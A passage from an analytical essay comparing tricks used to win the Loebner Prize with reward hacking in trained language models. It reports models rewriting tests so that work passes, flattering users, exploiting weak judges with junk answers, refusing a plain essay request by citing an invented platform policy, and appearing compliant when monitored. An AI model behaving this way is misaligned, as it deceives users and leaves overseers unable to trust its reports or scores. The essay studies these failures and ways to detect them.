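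At the start, the odds of a joke are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each round multiplies the odds by e^(5 × (0.6 − 0.5)), which is about 1.65. After one round the odds are 0.41, so 29 per cent of the replies are jokes. After five rounds they are 0.25 × e^2.5, or 3.05, so 75 per cent are jokes.

| Rounds of selection | Share of replies that are jokes | Average judged score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.520 |
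| 1 | 29% | 0.529 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.540 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.553 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.565 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.575 |

The score rises in every round, but the program understands no more than it did at the start, and the share of messages it answers directly has fallen from four in five to one in four. Anyone who watched only the score would report steady progress.

An author could get a similar result without knowing about exponential weights, simply by deleting the replies that judges reject. Suppose a script has 100 replies, 20 of them jokes, and judges accept 60 per cent of the jokes and half of the straight answers. That leaves 12 jokes and 40 straight answers, so jokes now make up 23 per cent of the script. After five rounds they make up 38 per cent. Real contest authors had a harder job, because judges ranked whole conversations and the authors had to guess which replies had affected the ranking.

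Whether the jokes become more or less common depends entirely on the judges. If they followed up on the jokes and scored them 0.4, five rounds of selection at the same pressure would cut the share of jokes from 20 per cent to 2.

### Earlier comparisons with Goodhart's law

Several writers have applied Goodhart's law to Turing's test. In *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2013) imagines a school inspector who is impressed that a class of 14-year-olds can discuss the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. Armstrong argues that, similarly, a program designed to track rats would be very impressive if it happened to pass a Turing test, but the first programs to pass would be built to do so. He recommends varied tests that designers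 have not seen.

Armstrong was partly right. GPT-4.5 was a general assistant, not a program built for the test, but it beat the human participants only with a persona that researchers had selected for that purpose.

Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, presents the link between the Turing test and Goodhart's law as a new criticism, although Armstrong had made it ten years earlier. Kaas still counts a pass as evidence of a certain kind of intelligence, and proposes adding to the test rather than abandoning it, so that it yields more evidence.

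The philosopher Raphaël Millière applies the law to current AI companies. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, he traces their habit of advertising high scores on behavioural tests back to Turing, and argues that researchers should study the mechanisms inside the systems instead of chasing scores. His complaint is about benchmarks, which can mislead people even when a computer marks the answers. Comparing contest judges with the raters who train models therefore needs a further step, which the selection formula provides.

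### When judges can ask less

Restricting judges should make exploitation easier, because a judge can discover that a program lacks an answer only by asking the question. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the power of questions using the interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a questioner becomes almost certain of something by asking questions that the other party cannot predict. If a judge can sensibly say any of ten things at each turn, a programmer might prepare for all 100,000 possible conversations of five turns, but never for the 10²⁰ possible conversations of twenty turns.

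A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a quicker way to exhaust the stored replies. The judge asks whether a big toe or a jumbo jet is heavier, then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier, and then which of the two questions is better for exposing a computer. The last answer depends on both earlier questions, so the programmer would need a reply for every pair of questions.

The 1991 rules prohibited such questions, as well as both tricks that Weintraub suggested for unmasking his own program. Shieber argues that the topic limit failed to make the programs' task easier, which was its purpose. He compares it to restricting a calculating machine to even numbers, which leaves multiplication just as difficult. He also quotes an anonymous reviewer's view that "none of the conditions assumed by Turing are redundant for a meaningful test", including unlimited time and subject matter.

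Entrants exploited the time limit too. According to Hutchens, one made his program type so slowly that judges had time for only a question or two. The judges who read PARRY transcripts could not ask any questions, and they did no better than chance even when the program had picked its replies at random.

The programs did worse when the organizers lifted the restrictions in 1995, though this may have been partly because the judges were experts. Whalen's system, which suited a single declared topic, had won in 1994, but Weintraub's program, which used non sequiturs, won the open contest. Freer questions made the programs easier to recognize as machines, but a program could still win with evasive replies.

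Extra time seems to help judges less than extra questions. Judges did not do reliably better against LLaMa-3.1 with fifteen minutes than with five, and the Finnish judges, who had far longer but asked few questions, did about as well as chance.

### When judges can check more

Probing questions worked well against scripted programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that fairly obvious questions easily exposed the programs in a decade of Loebner transcripts. Gibberish and jailbreaks worked best against language models, though few judges tried them.

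The training experiments give cleaner evidence, because researchers could change what the judge could check while keeping most other things the same. Wen and colleagues' models were far less misleading when trained on the true reward than when trained on imperfect rewards. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a weaker AI judge led to gaming sooner. In another case, white lines stopped a robot from faking a grasp.

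Expertise alone did little to help the computer scientists who read PARRY transcripts or the judges in 2025 who knew how language models work. They needed a question or a test that let them use their knowledge.

An exact check also has to measure the right thing. The boat-racing game counted points perfectly, but the agent drove in circles. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such failures from those of human ratings. When a reward based on unit tests or a proof checker favours bad outputs, somebody has specified the check wrongly. But when a reward based on people's preferences does so, the bias may accurately reflect what those people prefer, and a better-fitted reward model will then reproduce it.

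Judges' questions also work less well once contestants know them. Hutchens saw in the transcripts that judges tried arithmetic and made-up words, so he wrote joke replies to both. This supports Armstrong's advice to keep tests secret, which is easier in a contest than in training, where every reward gives the model some information about the judge.

### Small contests and chance

The 1991 result is unlikely to be luck, even though the contests had few judges and entries. If the judges' eight errors about programs had fallen at random among their sixty verdicts, the chance of any program collecting five or more, as Weintraub's did, would be only about 1 in 80. His program therefore probably had an advantage, although the calculation doesn't show whether it came from the topic, the typing or something else.

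HeX's victory is much weaker evidence. Five programs competed in 1996, so if all had been equally good, each would have had a one-in-five chance of winning. The difference between the 1995 contest and earlier ones is also based on only a few programs and judges.

The argument from selection holds despite this objection because it doesn't rely on the contests as experiments. The formula is arithmetic, and the evidence that judges favour particular traits comes mainly from larger studies, such as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 15,000 comparisons. The contests are useful as examples in which people can read the tricks line by line.

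### Dennett's defence of the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought critics blamed Turing's test for the faults of its imitations. His essay *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, concludes that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere, according to *Turing Tests*, a message to an AI mailing list (Firschein, 1986).

Dennett explained the idea with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Few places could pass without having much else to offer. Dennett admitted that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, athletes and a cook and renting a Rembrandt. He thought similar cheating would be hopeless in an unrestricted conversation, since nobody could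 prepare for every question. In his summary of a later reprint, *Can Machines Think?* (2004), Dennett says that people underestimate the test by orders of magnitude and that a computer is unlikely ever to pass it.

Dennett tried to apply this view as chairman of the Loebner Prize committee. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) reports that he and Danny Bobrow proposed a qualifying round modelled on the compulsory "school figures" of ice skating. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with an unstated premise, before they could compete before the judges. Loebner rejected the plan and Dennett resigned. Dennett told Salon that serious laboratories stayed away because "the rules didn't permit putting a real strain on the competitors", and he compared the contest to a race down a mountain won by the first car to drive off the cliff.

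Dennett blames the contest's rules, which supports the analogy, because specification gaming happens when a scoring rule misses its purpose. The qualifying round he proposed resembles training with checkable rewards. It would have kept out programs that could only joke, though entrants might have built narrow tricks for handling pronouns, as Shieber reported of the Message Understanding Conferences.

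Dennett's confidence in free questioning has held up less well. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment could ask GPT-4.5 anything, and most of them made small talk. Dennett could answer that five or fifteen minutes with an ordinary judge is still a weakened version of the test. But then the strength of the test depends on finding judges who use it well, and RLHF has the same problem with its raters.

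### Hayes and Ford's case against the game

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford made a more radical criticism, arguing that better rules could not save the test. A program passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a person. Psychology students learn early not to design experiments that succeed by finding no difference, because a critic can always ask whether looking harder or differently would have revealed one. A pass may mean that the program is intelligent or that the judge was not clever enough, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

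Hayes and Ford illustrate this with Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Research had found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, such as "crimson" where a man would say "red". A judge who knew this would look for such words, and a man who expected that would learn to use them. Every new finding about how men and women talk would change the game, so it has no stable endpoint. Judges' expectations also change. People once found ELIZA quite human-like, but by 1991 judges immediately recognised a similar program as a machine.

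They also object to what the game rewards. A player must keep thinking about the impression it makes and persuade the judge that the human opponent is the machine. They conclude that a program built to win would be "an artificial con artist", and cite the Loebner winner's deliberate typing mistakes as an example. They think disguising a machine's inhuman talents is as silly as gluing a beak onto an aeroplane.

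This last criticism applies much less to model training. Raters usually judge which answer is better, so an accurate and openly machine-written answer can get the top score, and the model has no human opponent to discredit. Training on such ratings may make a model persuasive as a by-product, whereas the contest required persuasion.

The point about finding nothing does carry over. When one of Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran a few tests on a faulty program and accepted it, the approval showed only that this person had found no mistake in ten minutes. A reward model trained on such verdicts learns which outputs pass that much checking. More careful raters would raise the standard, but one could still ask Hayes and Ford's question of them.

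## Where hand-written scripts differ from learned optimization

The selection formula applies equally to a programmer who deletes bad jokes from a script and to an algorithm that adjusts billions of parameters. It leaves out the searcher's goal, who could see the trick, and whether the trick works elsewhere. Contest programs and trained models differ on all three points, though sometimes less than one would expect.

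### Whether fooling the judges was the aim

A Loebner entrant who fooled a judge was doing what the contest asked, whereas developers don't want an assistant to mislead its users. This suggests that only the trained models gamed anything. The argument has four steps:

1. To game the prize, a program had to meet its rule while missing its purpose.
2. The prize rule rewarded the program that judges ranked as most human-like, and its purpose was to find the program that could best pass for a person.
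3. A program that judges take for a person does pass for one, whatever its method.
4. Contest winners therefore satisfied the rule and served its purpose, so they did not game it.

The second step is the weak one, because the contest had larger purposes than its rule. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner gave three reasons for founding the contest. The main one was to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. He also wanted to advance AI. Finally, as a trained sociologist, he wanted to run a social experiment to see whether a small effort by one person could set off work he thought the field was ready for.

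Weintraub's 1991 win helped to develop the test by exposing a fault in the rules that the committee had missed in almost two years of planning, but it did nothing to advance AI. Loebner expected the two aims to go together. In a letter to Salon, he thought it likely that any program able to pass a Turing test would also do well on other measures of intelligence (Loebner, 2003). No program won his grand prize, so the annual winners don't refute him. But HeX came first even though its own author thought the entrants no more capable than the programs of thirty years earlier, so a high rank was no sign of intelligence.

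The committee also refused to treat a win as proof that a program had passed the Turing test. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass. Shieber reports that Dennett, acting for the committee, threatened Weintraub with a lawsuit unless he stopped, and that Weintraub apparently complied.

The contest programs satisfied the prize rule, but if the target was progress in AI, their wins are clear cases of specification gaming.

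Developers' aims can be just as mixed. A company wants people to enjoy its product, and many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Its flattery counts as gaming only because OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it. Even when the aims are clear, contest judges differ from ChatGPT users in having agreed to a game in which the other side tries to mislead them.

### Who knows about the trick

Hutchens could list every trick in HeX and explain its purpose, but in training, people can reward a behaviour without noticing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style. OpenAI says it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, including goblins and gremlins. The use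 of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched.

The goblins misled nobody, but a misleading habit can arise in the same way. Sycophancy can grow in the way Shapira and colleagues describe even if nobody wants a model that flatters.

This makes it hard to say who deceives. Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to give them a false belief. Weintraub did that to his judges, with their consent. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment also ended up with false beliefs, but the researchers had not tried to cause them, and the training algorithm only adjusted numbers. The model could be the deceiver, but it may only have been guessing. The shop assistant studied by Liang and colleagues is more plausibly a deceiver, since it misreported facts that it could still work out.

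Some models also seem to recognize that they are cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed models as they learned to write code that passed faulty tests. It measured whether a model could judge its own answer to be wrong, recognize that the tests were only a stand-in for correctness, and reason about how to exploit them. These abilities appeared before sustained cheating and predicted when it would begin and how bad it would get. This is evidence of knowledge in a limited sense, and only for coding tasks with loopholes that the researchers already knew about, and it does not settle whether the models intend anything.

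Script writers and developers of learned systems also differ only in degree in how well they understand what they have made. Weintraub knew what he had written but not whether the topic or the typing had won him the prize, and Hutchens could not predict what MegaHAL would say. Developers sometimes have warning of a problem, as when testers raised concerns with OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. A developer who learns of a trick and leaves the reward unchanged is in much the same position as Weintraub, except that the users never agreed to take part in a contest.

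### How much feedback the search receives

In 1991 each program received ten rankings. An entrant who received ten at every annual contest from 1991 to 2019 would have collected 290. Contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT. If each ranking covered only four answers, it gave six pairwise comparisons, for a total of about 200,000.

Developers can collect even more judgments when the judge is a model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judge models on examples that a larger model had graded.

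| Case | Feedback collected | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | 10 rankings per program | Members of the public |
| Loebner Prize, 1996 | 5 rankings per program | Five judges |
| Simulated backflip, 2017 | About 900 comparisons | Researchers |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About forty contractors |
| Small judge models, 2026 | About 164,000 graded examples | A larger model |

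These figures count only the judgments used to build a reward. During optimization, the model also receives a score for every answer it writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many rewarded answers it takes for a trick to become common. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model deciding whether each answer matched the correct one. Some such judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

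Each run had 300 training steps, with 256 answers in each, or 76,800 answers in all. The researchers reasoned that training can strengthen a trick only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore defined a trick's exposure as

exposure = N × p × a

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose one trick makes up 2 per cent of the answers and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time. It earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second trick that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, but that appears in only 0.5 per cent of the answers, earns about 1.2. The first should win, although the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

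The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Tricks took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. A contest author who received ten verdicts a year would need about 23 years to collect 234, and each verdict would cover a whole conversation instead of a single reply.

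The speed depended on the researchers first putting junk answers into the model's training examples. Without those examples, the model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the tricks would have earned about eight rewards in a whole run. No trick took hold in the runs without planted examples.

Weintraub thought of "whimsical conversation" before any program had tried it. A training algorithm can strengthen only what the model already writes from time to time, though longer training gives the model more chances to come across something new. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the most effective trick emerged only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

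### Reading a script and tracing a habit

Anyone with HeX's source code could find the rule that made it accuse judges of bad grammar, but OpenAI had to work out from its model's behaviour why it mentioned goblins, because no line of code in a neural network makes it do so. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared answers written by the model during training that mentioned the creatures with those that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found this, and that model had the same habit, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

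Researchers can also look inside a model. The detector in Wen and colleagues' experiment was meant to do this and failed, but other attempts have gone better. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that a model's activations showed signs of the abilities that precede cheating before the model had written its answer.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, collected 500 good answers and 500 answers that exploited the reward model, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward barely distinguished them. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the two groups average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. A small classifier that read the reward model's activations gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The activations therefore contained information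 about the exploits that the reward model's final score did not reflect.

The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and the researchers checked their good examples against known correct results. A developer without that access or those results still has much more trouble finding a trained exploit than a line in a script.

Reading a script also doesn't show why judges fall for it, only what the program will do. Nobody can now rerun the 1991 contest with the typing of Weintraub's program and a different topic. With a learned model, researchers can repeat the training with one thing changed. Lyu and colleagues did this to separate the effects of a judge's blind spots from those of the model's tendencies.

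### Whether a trick works elsewhere

A scripted reply works in the situations its author expected, and can be absurd in others, as with Whalen's janitor. But some scripted tricks also work on new judges. An evasive manner, for example, works on anyone who is patient with evasive people, and Weintraub won again after the topics and rules had changed.

Exploits learned in training can also work on new judges, as Liu and colleagues found by accident. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, as their standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its grades. They then trained other language models to get high grades from these small judges, and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

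When the small judges graded without reasoning first, the trained models reached the highest possible reward using exploits that did not work on the larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, whose grades fell. When the small judges reasoned before grading, gpt-oss-120b's grades rose too. This seemed to show that the training had succeeded, but the researchers read the answers and found that it had not.

One model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse requests. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern.

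The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark in which a model compares answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the refusing model to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time in creative writing. This placed the refusing model above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. Two other starting models trained in the same way did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

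In a second version of the experiment, the judge compared two answers. The model learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 mistook them for the user's requirements. Hayes and Ford had complained that the imitation game rewards a player for discrediting its opponent, and the model learned to discredit the rival answer in much the same way.

Learned exploits can also spread to new tasks, which a contest script could hardly do because it had only one task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a test of the solution in another. The model could edit both files and earned a reward if the test passed, so it could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer.

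When the researchers trained eight ordinary models this way, only two learned to cheat. They then tried training models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and because the researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do, about 1.2 per cent of the examples contained cheating. Several models that had not cheated before now began to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96 per cent of the puzzles. Models that had learned to cheat also did so on standard programming benchmarks. But Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same examples, almost never cheated.

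Beigi and colleagues found a link between less similar tasks. They trained a model to exploit a reward in programming, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent although no reward encouraged it. A model trained on sycophancy cheated on 28.3 per cent of programming tasks, up from 4.2. However, the researchers had trained these models as attackers, to find weaknesses and avoid detection. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the increase may come from the training in general and not from learning to cheat.

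The goblins are an example of the same kind of spread in a widely used product. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped the habit spread.

The most worrying results go beyond cheating. Beigi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards also learned to appear compliant when monitored and pursue other aims when not. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports independently replicating the basic effect, in which learning to exploit rewards made models behave worse on unrelated tests. Telling models during training that the exploit was acceptable (inoculation prompting) reduced the effect, but training them on invented documents to instil a belief meant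 to do the same did not.

These experiments show that learned exploits can spread, but they give less evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Khalifa and colleagues' eight models mostly did not cheat until they had been exposed to cheating, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks they studied.

### When a model improves and cheats at once

Hutchens announced that he had won with tricks, so HeX's victory did not mislead anyone about its abilities for long. Training on human feedback usually makes a model better in some ways and also more prone to exploit its judges' errors, and either change can raise its score.

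Beigi and colleagues found that ordinary training against a reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 62 per cent of the time. The trained model's sycophancy rate also rose, from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. A developer who measured only helpfulness and preference would have correctly seen a large improvement but missed the rise in sycophancy.

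The timing makes the problem harder to notice. In the sycophancy experiment, the reward and the model's true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged, but in programming they diverged early and abruptly. The researchers' account of the programming case is inconsistent. They describe true performance as collapsing below its starting level, but their main results show the trained model solving more problems on hidden tests than before.

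Holding the model closer to its starting point reduced sycophancy to 53.8 per cent but also cut helpfulness to 70.1. The researchers got much better results by reducing the reward for any answer that their classifier flagged as an exploit. Sycophancy fell to 36.4 per cent, while helpfulness stayed at 78.6. A developer with such a detector could therefore reduce the exploits without giving up the gains.

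### Judges who expect to be fooled

Loebner judges knew that some hidden parties were programs trying to pass as people. The anonymous reviewer Shieber quotes considered this awareness one condition of a meaningful test. Most raters and users are not looking for a trick. They ask which answer is better, and a confident answer seems to deserve some trust.

Suspicion helps judges only if they can act on it. The rules prevented that in 1991, and the Finnish judges in 2026 did it badly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled even though they earned extra pay for correct verdicts.

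Developers can tell a model judge to be suspicious, but this doesn't always work. Liu and colleagues saw models try to manipulate judges in an early trial, so they wrote rules against it into the judge's instructions. When the refusing model succeeded anyway, they added rules against its specific trick, but their large judge still failed to detect it.

Model judges also respond to features that should not matter. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of the twelve such biases tested. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that can also process images prefer their own outputs and wordier versions of the same answer.

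Newer judges have improved in some respects. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Each judge saw two answers, one known to be better, and the researchers checked whether its verdict changed after an irrelevant edit, such as swapping the answers' order or adding a fake citation. Swapping the order hardly affected the verdicts of the language models from 2026, but it affected those of all eight typed decision models.

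Emotional tone affected the typed decision models most. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. Arena's voters tended to prefer emotional answers to neutral ones, but the questions in this test were mostly about mathematics and science, where an emotional answer is stranger. Biases like these may matter more in future because typed decision models cost 37 times less to run than the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for large-scale judging.

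A judge that is more accurate overall can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two small judges, an older one and a newer version made by training it further. On ordinary answers, the newer judge was right 97.9 per cent of the time and the older one 93.3 per cent. But the newer judge accepted a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the older one. The model learned to exploit the newer judge in all three runs and the older judge in one.

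Developers can test model judges as often as they like before training starts, which is an advantage over human judges. Lyu and colleagues tried each of 14 junk answers on 471 problems, and the largest judge they tested, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted essentially only one of the 14. They also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks. In three of the four, their exposure scores predicted which trick the model would turn to next.
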